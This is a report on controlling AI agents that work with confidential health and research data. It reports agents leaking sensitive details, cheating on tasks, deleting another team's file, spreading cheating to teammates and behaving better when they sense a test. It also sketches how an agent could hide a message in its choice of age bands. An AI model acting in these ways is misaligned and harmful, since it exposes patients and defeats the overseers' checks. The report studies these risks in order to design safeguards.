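After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the agent's tools and asked it for a sensitive detail. Depending on the model, agents disclosed it in 16.67% to 57.53% of cases. Five models disclosed it more often when the data carried a confidentiality warning, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such warnings can backfire. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they didn't test the same cases with and without a warning, so other differences between the cases could explain the result. It does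 show that operators shouldn't rely on warnings.

Neither benchmark tested people on the same work, so the results do not show that agents are worse than staff. A busy clerk might also open the whole record or write too much in a ticket. Hu and colleagues did not give the agents the table of permitted disclosures, so their test measures judgement rather than obedience to an explicit rule.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a broader kind of straying from the task. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes fooling the system that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that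 another team was using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps in the ranking may mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest.

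An operator needs more than one score to vet an agent. The newest Gemini models, for example, resisted planted instructions well but cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Permission for one task

Agents are unreliable at judging the limits of a task, so an operator can set those limits for them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person in charge of the work and someone responsible for the data or privacy decide together what the task needs, rather than leaving this to the agent. The system can then enforce their decision by giving the agent access to only certain sources or fields. Hu and colleagues point to recent work that grants an agent permission for one task and purpose instead of standing access.

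A credential is the digital key that a system checks before it grants access. For the hospital's inhaler study, a credential for a single task might work like this:

1. The analyst writes down the purpose, which is to compare hospital admissions among asthma patients who did and did not switch inhalers.
2. A data manager approves the prescription and admission columns but leaves out names, addresses and doctors' letters.
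3. The system gives the agent a credential that can read those columns and write to one folder for two hours.
4. If the agent requests a letter, the system refuses and alerts the analyst.
5. After two hours the credential stops working, and another task needs a new one.

The steps are an inference from the recommendations and from research services' practice of connecting only approved datasets to a project. They would have stopped the unnecessary collection that *PrivacyPeek* measured, whatever the agent's intentions. They also limit the damage from a planted instruction, because a hijacked agent can reach only what its task needs. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second should get no wider permissions than the first.

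The main difficulty is that nobody can predict all the data an investigation will need. If admissions rise unexpectedly, the agent may have good reason to look at patients' other drugs. A data manager who receives 50 requests a day for additional data will be tempted to approve broad access in advance. A credential also controls only which records the agent can read, not what it does with them, so an agent with access to the right columns could still single out one patient.

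### A person who answers for the agent

Someone has to answer for what the agent does within those limits. An agent could work under a sponsor, as provisionally accredited researchers do at ONS, with the sponsor's access and career at stake. This would also fit the European rule on named users if the law treats the agent as its sponsor's tool.

A sponsor can realistically supervise one junior colleague, but not 1,000 agents that each finish a task every few minutes. If the sponsor cannot see what the agents are doing, the arrangement identifies someone to blame but prevents very little. A service could limit how many agents one person sponsors, send that person the alerts, and let them stop a run. The institution should also be accountable, because it decides how many agents its staff must supervise.

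### What a test record is worth

An operator can test an agent far more thoroughly than a research service can vet a person. The operator can give the agent the same chance to steal data thousands of times, resetting its memory after each attempt, which is impossible with a person. The records can be invented so that failures harm nobody. The operator can also change one detail of the situation and see whether the agent behaves differently.

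Operators can quantify the remaining risk by testing an agent repeatedly. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it completes *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 3,000 clean runs an operator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A researcher's degree certificate and signed declaration provide no comparable figure. However, a failure rate of one in 1,000 still means about 100 failures in 100,000 tasks.

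The arithmetic applies only if the work resembles the tests, and Vaid's experiments give good reason to doubt that it will. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with no examples to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Testing a single agent on a clean task would miss most of this behaviour.

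Asking an agent what it would do is even less informative. Earlier research cited by both Hu et al. and Zhang et al. found that models' stated views on privacy poorly predicted what they did with tools. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model could still notice that the situation looks artificial.

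Testers can miss failures, too. AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may overlook some cases, and NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about the tool it used to search old test records. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the mildest instructions, whereas the NIST audit found it in 0.3% of records from the same family of exercises. The two figures count different things and come from different runs, so the gap doesn't mean that NIST missed nearly all the cheating. But an operator who saw only the lower figure could badly misjudge the model it was about to use.

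A test record also applies to only one combination of model, instructions and tools. ONS accredits a researcher for five years, but a developer may replace a model within months, and a new tool can give an unchanged model new ways to fail. The operator would have to test again after each important change. Remote attestation could then confirm that the running agent is the one that passed.

No agreed test exists yet for admitting an agent to confidential data. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has drafted a list of 25 privacy risks from agents and hopes to have benchmarks based on it in 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). Until then, operators have better grounds for rejecting an agent that fails a test than for trusting one that passes. They could keep testing after admission by mixing a few invented patients into the real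 records. If an invented patient's details turned up in a ticket or file that should not contain them, the operator would learn of a lapse during ordinary work, perhaps before the agent made the same mistake with a real patient.

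## Checking tables and statistics before release

Even a vetted analyst can produce a table that reveals something about an individual. Output checkers find and reduce this risk in statistics before release, using a set of methods called statistical disclosure control. Most of the rules are simple arithmetic, so software can apply many of them, whoever made the table.

### What a table can reveal

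Identity disclosure happens when a reader can tell which person a figure describes. Attribute disclosure happens when the reader learns something new about a person, such as an illness or a salary. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, gives an imaginary street survey in Cardiff about Welsh independence:

| | For | Against | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh speakers | 14 | 4 | 9 |
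| Others | 1 | 12 | 6 |

A friend who knows that one participant speaks no Welsh and wants independence can find that person in the table. This is identity disclosure, but the friend has learned nothing new. If another table gave the average income of each group, the friend would learn the person's income. Recognition alone is not usually an unlawful disclosure, according to *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health. Ritchie would still avoid publishing the count of one, because people who think they have recognised someone may complain even if they are wrong.

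A table can also disclose an attribute without singling anyone out. Eurostat's *Understanding output checking* mentions a survey in which every member of a group admits to taking illegal drugs. Anyone who knows that a neighbour belongs to the group learns that the neighbour has taken drugs. This is called group disclosure or class disclosure. A checker should look closely at any category in which everyone or no one has a trait.

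A large group gives no protection here, but the context may. In one of Ritchie's tables, from 2002, none of the 2,624 workers aged 16 or 17 earned less than the minimum wage. This would reveal something about all of them if they had been entitled to a minimum wage, but Britain had none for their age group at the time. Statisticians call such an expected zero a structural zero, and a checker can ignore it. Occasionally, the public might need to know what a table reveals about a group. If a table showed that no child on free school meals had a computer, for example, Ritchie would refer the decision whether to release it to someone senior.

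### Minimum counts

The most common rule is that every figure must be based on data from at least *t* people. An average for one person reveals that person's value, and an average for two lets each person work out the other's value from their own. Three is therefore the smallest defensible minimum, as long as no two of them share what they know. Most organisations use five or ten for a margin of safety. The people must also be independent of one another, so seven members of one family may count as a single household.

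Percentages need the same check. One person out of the 19 non-Welsh speakers in Cardiff is 5.3%, and a reader who knows the total can easily work out that the percentage represents one person.

Hiding a small count is harder than it looks. Ritchie gives this table of a school's former pupils, for which the minimum is ten:

| Higher education | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
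| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

If the analyst removes only the 8 and the 4, a reader can recover them from the totals, since 29 − 21 = 8 and 22 − 18 = 4. The analyst must either drop the totals or also hide the 21 and the 18, a step statisticians call secondary suppression. With all four hidden, the number of college women could be anything from 0 to 12.

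Other figures in the table can undo this protection. Ritchie's version includes women's average salaries, which are £40,473 for university, £39,632 for college and £40,241 for vocational school. If the table also gave the correct average for all 116 women, £40,407, only one of the 13 possible splits would fit, with eight women in the college group and four in the vocational group. Ritchie calls it good practice to remove the figures attached to hidden counts too.

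Merging categories is usually better than hiding counts. Combining college and vocational school gives 39 men and 12 women, so nothing needs hiding. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance for British government statisticians, also recommends trying this first.

### Totals that one contributor dominates

A total can include many contributors and still reveal roughly how much the largest one contributed. Suppose three firms have turnovers of 900, 60 and 40, and a statistical office publishes the total of 1,000. The second firm can subtract its own 60 and estimate the largest firm's turnover as 940. This estimate is only 4.4% too high, because it includes the smallest firm's turnover of 40.

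The p% rule blocks totals that allow such a close estimate. With the values in order from the largest, *x*₁, to the smallest, *x*ₙ, a total passes if

(*x*₃ + *x*₄ + … + *x*ₙ) / *x*₁ ≥ *p*

Here the left side is 40 / 900, or 4.4%, so the total fails at *p* = 10%. It would still fail if 500 tiny firms shared the turnover of 40, even though 502 firms would pass any ordinary minimum count. An office worried that the second and third firms might pool their figures can also leave *x*₃ out of the sum.

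A related test, the NK rule, limits the largest few contributors' combined share of the total. With a limit of 90% for the top two, the example fails again, because they account for 96%. The two tests can disagree, as they do for a list of 20 amounts in Ritchie, where the largest are £2,301 and £624 and the other 18 add up to £300. The list passes the p% rule at 10% because £300 is 13% of the largest amount, but it fails the NK rule at 90% because the top two make up 90.7% of the total.

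The Government Analysis Function advises offices to keep the limits used in these checks secret. Suppose a total turnover of 1,000 has passed the check, and the second-largest firm, with a turnover of 60, knows that *p* is 10%. The other firms' turnovers add up to 940, and because the total passed, the smaller firms' combined turnover must be at least 10% of the largest firm's. The second-largest firm can therefore work out that the largest firm's turnover is at most about 855. Without knowing *p*, it could only have put the maximum at 940.

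Ritchie thinks dominance rarely causes harm in practice. To estimate the largest firm's figure from a total, the second-largest firm has to know that it is second, and big competitors such as BP and Shell probably know more about each other than they could learn that way. Still, a person checking the table can easily miss dominance, because the published figure doesn't show it.

### Two safe tables that reveal one person

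Suppose a hospital reports that 12 patients from a district were treated for alcohol dependence and spent a total of 96 nights on the ward. A later table leaves out one village and reports 11 patients and 65 nights. Both tables meet a minimum count of ten patients, but subtracting one from the other shows that the village had one such patient, who stayed for 31 nights. A neighbour who noticed that someone was away for a month might then infer that the person was being treated for alcohol dependence.

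This is called differencing. An attacker could do it on purpose, as with the two BMI averages, but it can also happen by accident when categories change. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of one table with age groups 0–4 and 5–9 and another with 0–5 and 6–10, which together reveal figures for five-year-olds. Using the same categories throughout prevents this. One reason to merge small categories rather than hide them is that the analyst will probably use the merged categories in later tables too.

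Ritchie says there is little evidence on how often differencing affects research outputs. Researchers select and clean their data so differently that two projects rarely produce tables that differ by exactly one person. The risk is greater within a single project. Higher minimum counts make a difference of one person less likely, but checkers generally look up earlier releases only if they suspect that someone has requested nearly the same output several times. The risk from a long series of releases needs separate controls.

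### Which statistics need a close look

Researchers use too many statistical methods for each to have its own rule, so Ritchie and colleagues sorted them into 14 groups, called "statbarns", each containing methods with similar disclosure risks. For instance, a pie chart belongs with frequency tables because a reader can turn it back into counts.

Each group of statistics is either "safe" or "unsafe". Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for people who use confidential data, uses the clearer terms "low review" and "high review". A checker can approve a low-review statistic without knowing anything about the data. The table covers the main groups.

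| Type of statistic | Review | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, percentages, histograms | High | Minimum count, zeros, subtraction |
| Averages and totals | High | Minimum count, dominance |
| Highest and lowest values | High | Whether the value reveals something about one person or the whole group |
| Medians and percentiles | High, though the risk is low | Enough people on each side of the dividing line |
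| Odds ratios | High, though the risk is low | The table of counts behind the ratio |
| Regression coefficients and correlations | Low | Degrees of freedom |
| Statistical tests | Low | Degrees of freedom |

A regression estimates how an outcome such as income varies with other characteristics. Its residual degrees of freedom are *N* − *K*, where *N* is the number of records and *K* is the number of coefficients estimated. A regression with 811 records and four coefficients has 807 degrees of freedom, far above the usual minimum of ten. If *K* equalled *N*, the regression would reproduce every outcome exactly, and anyone who knew a person's other characteristics could calculate that person's income.

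One kind of regression can pass this test even though it is equivalent to a table. Suppose an analyst explains wages using whether a person is male, whether the person is white, and the combination of the two. Adding the right coefficients together gives the average wage in each of the four groups. With 811 people, this regression would have 807 degrees of freedom even if one group contained a single person. Checkers call it a saturated model and should treat it as a table of averages. When Ritchie and colleagues put one in an exam for output checkers, the vast majority of candidates missed it.

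Ritchie is not worried about this, because a genuine researcher would have to be "extraordinarily incompetent and energetic" to get a harmful result this way. That is a reasonable view of human researchers, who seldom publish a regression with only two yes-or-no characteristics and their combination.

### Fixed rules and judgement

A rules-based system, such as DataSHIELD, applies fixed limits, and nobody can make an exception. If the minimum count is ten, a table with a count of nine fails. This approach is consistent and easy to automate, but it blocks some harmless results and may pass some harmful ones.

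In a principles-based system, the threshold of ten is a rule of thumb. The researcher can ask for an exception if the result is safe, the detail matters to the research, and such requests are rare. The checker can also refuse a result that meets the rule, for example because the patients are unusually easy to recognise. A service can set a stricter starting rule under this system because researchers can challenge it when it hinders their work.

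Ritchie wants the checker to ask whether the detail matters before assessing the risk, because a careful assessment takes time. The checker should then look for a plausible chain of events that would lead to harm. In one of Ritchie's examples, a chart of hourly pay by age shows a 45-year-old who earns far more than the others. If the data came from a single company, everyone might know that the top earner was the chief executive. Otherwise a reader would need unlikely outside information, such as a friend's remark about having taken part. Ritchie would release the chart. A checker who demanded proof that nobody could ever be identified would never finish, because someone can always imagine another way to identify a person.

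Most requests need none of this. Ritchie estimates that 90% are routine, 9% need some judgement, and 1% involve something new.

### How SACRO works

SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, is free software for the routine part of the work. Preen, Albashir and colleagues, in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe a process that begins while the researcher is still analysing the data:

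1. The service sets its limits in a file. By default, SACRO requires ten people per cell and ten degrees of freedom, sets *p* at 10%, and lets the two largest contributors make up no more than 90% of a total.
2. The researcher writes an ordinary command in Python, R or Stata and puts "acro" in front of it. SACRO produces the result and checks it at the same time.
3. The researcher sees the result beside a second table that marks each cell "ok" or names the test it failed. The researcher can then redesign the table or have SACRO hide the risky cells.
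4. To keep a result that failed, the researcher requests an exception and gives a reason. SACRO asks for any missing reasons at the end of the session.
5. SACRO saves the results, test reports, comments and requests. A human checker opens them in a viewer, which shows the risky cells in red, and approves or rejects each output. The viewer then packs the approved files for release.

In one example, a researcher asks for average grant income by year and type of grant, a table with 24 cells. Seven cells fail. Six have too few contributors, while the seventh has enough and fails only the p% rule, a problem nobody could have spotted from the average alone.

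The human checker makes the final decision. According to DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024), a presentation by the programme that paid for the software, a checker who overrides the software's recommendation must write a comment. SACRO will record any reason a researcher types for an exception, such as "Trust me, I'm a professor!" in Preen and colleagues' example, so the checker's judgement matters most there.

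Smith, Preen and colleagues (2023), in *SACRO*, explain why human and automated checks complement each other. Dominance is almost impossible for a person to check but easy for a computer. However, a computer cannot easily tell whether a zero is structural, so SACRO treats every zero as a possible disclosure by default.

A "pass" means only that a result has met the minimum tests. SACRO does not compare tables with one another, so it would pass both hospital tables in the village example. For regressions, it tests the degrees of freedom, but a saturated model can pass that test.

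Another limitation, which matters more for agents, is that a researcher can leave out "acro" and get an unchecked result. The viewer will still display the file, but without a risk assessment. This is acceptable when researchers want to cooperate and a person looks at everything anyway.

*A Calculus Gradient* (2026), a study of university students' results, describes a firmer barrier. Figures enter its database only through a program that rejects groups of fewer than ten students and counts how many it has rejected. But some older tables and files had come from outside that program, so the researchers had to find and check them separately.

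### What the trials found

The clearest result comes from Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish health data service, whose staff ran SACRO on outputs from past projects and compared the results with human checking. According to the project's final report, *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, the staff reported that SACRO "met the accuracy of a human output checker". They also found it easy to use, but wanted it to cover more of the statistical methods available in R.

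This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the report does not say how many outputs were tested or how many problems the software and the human checkers each missed. Matching a human checker may also be a modest achievement, since many candidates overlooked the saturated regression in the exam. Most past outputs were probably harmless, so even a poor checker would usually be right about them. A better trial would plant a known number of disclosive tables among ordinary ones and count how many the software and the people each caught.

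ONS began a longer trial in March 2025. Two people independently check every output from its Secure Research Service, so the software could save a lot of time. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reports that staff got the Python version and the viewer working, had compatibility problems with the Stata and R versions, and recruited three outside organisations as testers. The 14-month project has since finished, and DARE UK's summary, *SOAR*, says it provided "valuable insights" into how well the software finds risks compared with people, but gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

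Other early users ran into practical problems. Elizabeth Green, one of SACRO's developers, reports that some researchers' statistical software was too old to run SACRO, and that SACRO could not interpret a common Stata command until users split it into two steps. The UK Data Service planned its own trial, *SOCRATES*, from August 2025 to October 2026, to test whether such checking could save work without weakening security.

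The trials support using SACRO as a first check before a person reviews the output. They do not establish how often SACRO would miss a dangerous table if nobody reviewed the output afterwards. This matters for AI agents because their operators may want results released without waiting for a person.

### Which agent outputs fit the rules

The rules suit an agent that produces ordinary statistics. In the earlier asthma example, the two percentages represent 412 and 530 admitted patients, so they easily meet any usual minimum. An agent could also use SACRO's immediate feedback to merge small categories before a person sees the table.

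The operator would need to make the checks compulsory, for example by letting only the checking program create files for release. An agent that left out "acro" would then have no file to release. This is an inference from SACRO and the student database, which were designed for human researchers. The rules would still not cover much of what agents write. A minimum count doesn't apply to a summary of a doctor's letter or a message to a colleague, and trained models and program files need different checks.

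The rules may work less well even for a well-behaved agent, because it can run so many analyses. It can try 200 versions of a table in an afternoon, each with a slightly different set of patients, and submit several that pass. Some pairs of these tables may then differ by only one person. It may also try every combination of characteristics in a regression without noticing that it has built a saturated model. Ritchie could dismiss such cases because a person would hardly ever do the work involved, but an agent can do it easily.

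SACRO's feedback can disclose information if the agent is not supposed to see the records. The agent can infer that a group is small when its cell fails the minimum count, and that one contributor dominates when a cell fails the p% test. Someone who can already see the data learns nothing new from this feedback. An operator who hides the records should give the agent less detailed feedback, or run the tests only on the final version.

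The rules also assume that nobody is trying to smuggle information out. Ritchie says that output checking does not consider "bad hat" actors, because deliberate falsification probably cannot be detected and vetting should keep such people away. Vetting gives less assurance with an agent, which may follow a planted instruction after passing its tests and could smuggle information out without falsifying anything.

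Suppose an agent has to submit eight tables and may show patients' ages in five-year or ten-year bands in each. Someone outside knows that five-year bands stand for zero and ten-year bands for one. The agent's eight choices can then tell that person which diagnosis to pick from a list of 2⁸ = 256. Every table could be accurate, useful and based on thousands of patients. SACRO would pass them all, and a human checker would have no reason to question an age band.

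This works only if the agent has a reason to send the message and a recipient who knows the code. Such a leak is therefore less likely than one from a carelessly made table, but no minimum count would prevent it.

An operator can reduce the risk by fixing the age bands, the order of the rows and the rounding before the agent starts. Statistical offices do something similar for censuses when they allow only certain combinations of variables, although their purpose is to avoid small counts. For an agent, it would be a form of Lampson's masking, because the operator decides in advance what the output looks like. The agent would then be less free to present an unexpected finding well. It could also still choose which patients to exclude or which method to use, unless the operator fixed those too.

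## Checking models, code and other files that are hard to read

The rules for tables cover only part of what an agent produces. An agent that works with hospital records may also leave behind programs, notebooks, logs, a written report and a trained model. Human researchers create the same kinds of files, and staff at a British research environment have described what they found in some of them.

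### Three near-misses in Birmingham

PIONEER is a secure research environment for emergency and acute care records, run from University Hospitals Birmingham. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) describes three files there that contained more than they should have. Staff caught each one before it left the environment. To avoid exposing patients, the paper shows what happened using example files built from artificial data, mainly the ages, ethnic groups and vital signs of two invented groups of 100 patients.

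The first request was for figures on how well an AI model performed. The researchers had saved them with "pickle", a Python tool that saves objects from a program's memory in a file that only a program can read. The file also contained the table used to train the model, with a row for each patient. Staff could see that the file held a data table once they loaded it into Python. An agent could easily make this mistake, because saving everything in memory is a convenient way to pause a long task and resume it later.

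The second file contained a list that held a set of AI models and their performance figures. The figures were harmless, but one model was a support vector machine. Such a model sorts records into groups by drawing a boundary between them, and stores some of its training records, called support vectors, to define the boundary. The file therefore contained patients' data four layers down, in a part of the model the researchers may never have looked at.

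The researchers had standardised each stored value by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. But they had also asked to export summary figures that would let someone reverse this. If the average age is 56 and the standard deviation is 22, a stored value of 1.5 means that the patient is 56 + 1.5 × 22 = 89 years old.

The third file was a report in HTML, the format of web pages. The software that made it had embedded Excel spreadsheets in base-64, a way of writing any file as plain text. "Hello world" becomes "SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=", and a spreadsheet becomes many pages of similar gibberish. The spreadsheets included small counts that had not been hidden, some of them equal to one.

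In the published example, Baragilly and colleagues inserted records for 100 invented patients, with diagnoses, partial postcodes and admission times, into the underlying text of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code and results. The notebook looked normal in the program people usually use to read it, but the records were visible in a simple text editor.

### Why size and format did not settle the matter

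An unusually large file is a good reason for suspicion, and in several cases it prompted staff to look more closely. A table of summary statistics usually takes up a few kilobytes, while a table of thousands of patients may exceed a megabyte. But small files aren't necessarily safe. The support vector machine was small, and a table of 200 patients with ten measurements each needs only about 16 kilobytes, less than many charts. Size is also less useful for judging HTML reports, because it varies widely among them.

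The file format was also an unreliable guide to whether a person could check the contents. The HTML report was plain text, but a person without specialist knowledge could not have read the spreadsheets embedded in it. In pickle files, even the labels can mislead. Python lets a program put any data into almost any part of an object, so a field that normally holds a model's settings could hold patient records. An attacker can also give a malicious package the same name as a trusted one to make an object look familiar.

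Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. A checker who loads an agent's file to see whether it is safe may therefore run code the agent wrote, with the checker's own access. Staff should open such files in a separate sandbox or refuse them.

Baragilly and colleagues recommend refusing hard-to-read files where possible. They want researchers to export simple plain-text summaries, with small counts hidden, and do the formatting outside the environment. Software can convert some binary files into readable tables, but only if it recognises the package that made them, and someone has to update it whenever the package changes.

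PIONEER's staff first ask whether a request is allowed, and may refuse one that would take too much work to check. They then confirm that the file is what its name suggests, consider what could be hidden in that type of file, inspect the contents and get a senior colleague's approval. The study does not estimate how often these problems occur or how many the staff miss, but it is still useful because little else has been published. A search of the medical literature in September 2024 returned 287 results, and only one dealt directly with data leaving such environments.

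### Models that remember their training data

A specialist knew where to look for records in the support vector machine, but most trained models do not store them in one place. Training adjusts a model's weights until it reproduces patterns in the data, and a large model has enough weights to also retain details of particular people, which is called memorisation. Someone who queries the model in the right way may therefore learn about a patient, even though the model contains no row for that patient.

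DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) came from GRAIMATTER, a project on how environments could release models safely. The project found that even simple models are usually too big for a person to inspect, and that looking at a model doesn't show whether it discloses anything. It therefore recommends that staff attack each model before release, as an outsider might.

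The most widely studied attack is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given person's record was used to train the model. This may sound harmless, but if everyone in the training data had cancer, membership reveals the diagnosis. The attack works because models often behave differently on records they have already seen, for example by making more confident predictions. An environment can test for this as follows:

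1. Staff set aside some records and never give them to the researchers.
2. The researchers train a model on the rest and ask to release it.
3. Staff run the model on both sets of records.
4. An attack program flags the records that it thinks were used in training.
5. Staff compare the flags with the truth.

If the program flags 60 of 1,000 training records but only 10 of 1,000 records left out of training, the model is leaking information about its training data. If it flags 10 of each, this attack has found no leak. Without the records left out of training, staff could not tell how many flags were mistakes.

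SACRO-ML, a companion to the SACRO software for statistics, checks the type of model and its settings for known risks before training, then runs attacks on the model afterwards. The early check can prevent a lot of wasted work. For example, a support vector machine is a poor choice for a model that has to leave the environment, and it is better to tell researchers this before they spend a month building the model.

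This work requires skills that many services lack. DARE UK recommends hiring or training staff who understand machine learning, charging researchers for the extra checks, and considering outside help for the most technical work. It also recommends keeping a copy of the software that produced each released model, so that an auditor can reproduce the model.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack may mean that the model is safe, or that the attack was too weak. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, argue that testers should treat an attack as a measuring instrument and find out what it can detect before relying on it. They were responding to draft European guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, which ask organisations to document their tests but do not explain how to judge whether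 a test is any good.

One of their examples is a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If staff run it on 1,000 training records, they should expect one flag even if the model leaks nothing, and a few more flags would not stand out. The test could therefore miss a leak that affects several people in every thousand.

When nothing leaks, the chance of three or more flags is about 8%, and the chance of four or more is about 2%. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore need to see at least four flags. Suppose the model has memorised three patients and the attack flags all three. The total reaches four only if there is also at least one wrong flag, which has a probability of about 63%, so the tester would miss this leak more than a third of the time.

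Testing more records helps. With a million, the tester would expect about 1,000 wrong flags, give or take 32, so 100 memorised patients would probably stand out. But the tester would have to know the error rate very precisely. If the true rate were 1.1 in 1,000 instead of 1, there would be 100 extra flags without any leak.

A tester can find out what an attack can detect by planting a known leak. For example, staff could train a model on some invented patients, make sure it memorises them, and count how many the attack finds. Brännvall and colleagues describe existing methods of this kind. An operator could test the people and programs that check an agent's files in the same way, by hiding invented records in a notebook or a pickle file.

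Averages can also hide the people most at risk. A model may reveal almost nothing about 9,995 ordinary patients while memorising the records of five with a very rare disease. Under the draft guidelines, data are anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person, so Brännvall and colleagues want test reports to include results for the most vulnerable records. This is sensible, but the evidence about any one person is often too uncertain to show that the risk is small.

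Training a model with differential privacy helps protect the data without relying on tests of a particular attack, but it makes the model less accurate. Very simple models may need neither differential privacy nor attack tests. For example, a regression with a few coefficients, fitted to data from several thousand patients, is close to an ordinary summary statistic. Brännvall and colleagues leave open how far documentation alone can justify releasing such a model.

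They also recommend that the tester be sufficiently independent of the decision to release. An agent that has trained a model should therefore not choose the attacks used to test whether the model may be released. It could pick a weak attack without bad intentions, because a weak attack lets it finish the task.

### Keeping the model inside

Once someone has a copy of a model's weights, the environment's operators cannot get them back. If researchers publish a better attack three years later, anyone with a copy can use it on the model. If a patient withdraws consent after the release, nobody can remove that patient's influence from copies held elsewhere.

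UK LLC's ban on exporting trained models and the similar rule at ONS avoid this problem. These are reasonable policies for services that cannot yet test models properly. *HELICS* (2026), which describes a model that generates artificial genomes, likewise reports only summary results and withholds the trained model, even though its evaluation checked for memorised and nearly copied genomes.

A ban on exporting models still depends on someone recognising them. The support vector machine in Birmingham was inside a file that also held performance figures, and a researcher could have submitted that file without thinking of it as a model. A service that bans models but accepts pickle files may release some models by accident.

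Bans also prevent useful work. According to DARE UK, models have to leave the environment before they can help doctors or anyone else. A possible compromise is a query service, in which the model stays in the environment and approved users send it questions. The provider can then limit the questions, improve the model or shut the service down. However, an attacker can keep the answers already received and may spread questions over many accounts. Attacks can sometimes succeed even when the service returns only a category such as "high risk".

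### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is a generative model that predicts later medical events, such as a heart attack or a hospital admission, from a patient's coded medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people. According to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by the researchers, the first version used records from 1.5 million patients at one London hospital.

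NHS England paused the project within weeks of its public launch in May 2025. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the two main bodies for family doctors objected. Nobody had told the committee that family doctors' records, collected for COVID-19 research, had been used to train the model.

The campaign group medConfidential complained to the data protection regulator that July. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) accuses HDR UK of approving the project through its own process, without the independent review that NHS England promises for such data. It also argues that the records were still personal data. For instance, a mother's record keeps her children's birth dates, which are linked to all her diagnoses and almost certainly identify her if she has had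 three or more children.

The researchers stress that nothing left the environment. According to their slides, the model and its predictions remain inside it, and industry partners can access neither the model nor the data. King's College London described both the model and the records as under "strict NHS control". The researchers published a preprint in August 2026, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes at length. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and calculated overall performance figures for its predictions about COVID-19. They had not yet asked to export those predictions.

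medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) uses this admission against them. If no results had been checked for release, it argues, then either the publicity in 2025 had no basis or someone had seen results that should have gone through the output check. I think this is too strict. Much of the press release described what the model "could" do, which requires no results, and approved colleagues can look at results inside an environment without exporting them. The criticism is stronger against NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, which medConfidential quotes as saying that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". A reader would reasonably expect a demonstration to have published results behind it.

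The complaint about approvals partly succeeded. By medConfidential's account, the regulator decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, which ended the case against HDR UK. But the regulator also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. When NHS England's independent advisers reviewed other projects that HDR UK had approved in the same way, they initially declined to support most of them. That suggests the missing review mattered, although the advisers never considered Foresight.

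Neither side has shown whether Foresight memorised patients. medConfidential says the model may contain patient data that nobody can check for. Luc Rocher, an Oxford privacy researcher, gave a similar warning in comments reported by DESIblitz, calling privacy in powerful generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem". Rocher concluded that such models should stay under NHS control, as Foresight was. An attack test would have to be extremely sensitive to justify releasing Foresight. The small test above would often miss a leak affecting three people in every thousand, which would be 171,000 of the 57 million.

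medConfidential would also keep the model inside, and let out only what researchers learn from it. They could test the model in the environment and then publish a finding, such as which patients benefit most from a drug. Other people can read and challenge a finding like that, and a checker can assess it with the rules for tables. This would work well for much medical research. It would not work for a tool that has to make a prediction about the patient in front of a doctor, unless the hospital could send questions to the environment.

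medConfidential's approach is a good default for most agents. A company that asks an agent why customers are leaving needs the explanation and some figures, but rarely the model the agent trained along the way.

### Results that are dangerous whoever they describe

The checks so far protect people whose records are in the data. A February 2026 proposal would also use secure research environments to hold hazardous pathogen data, and would check whatever leaves for biosecurity risks. The computing environment could be much the same, but the output check would have to work differently.

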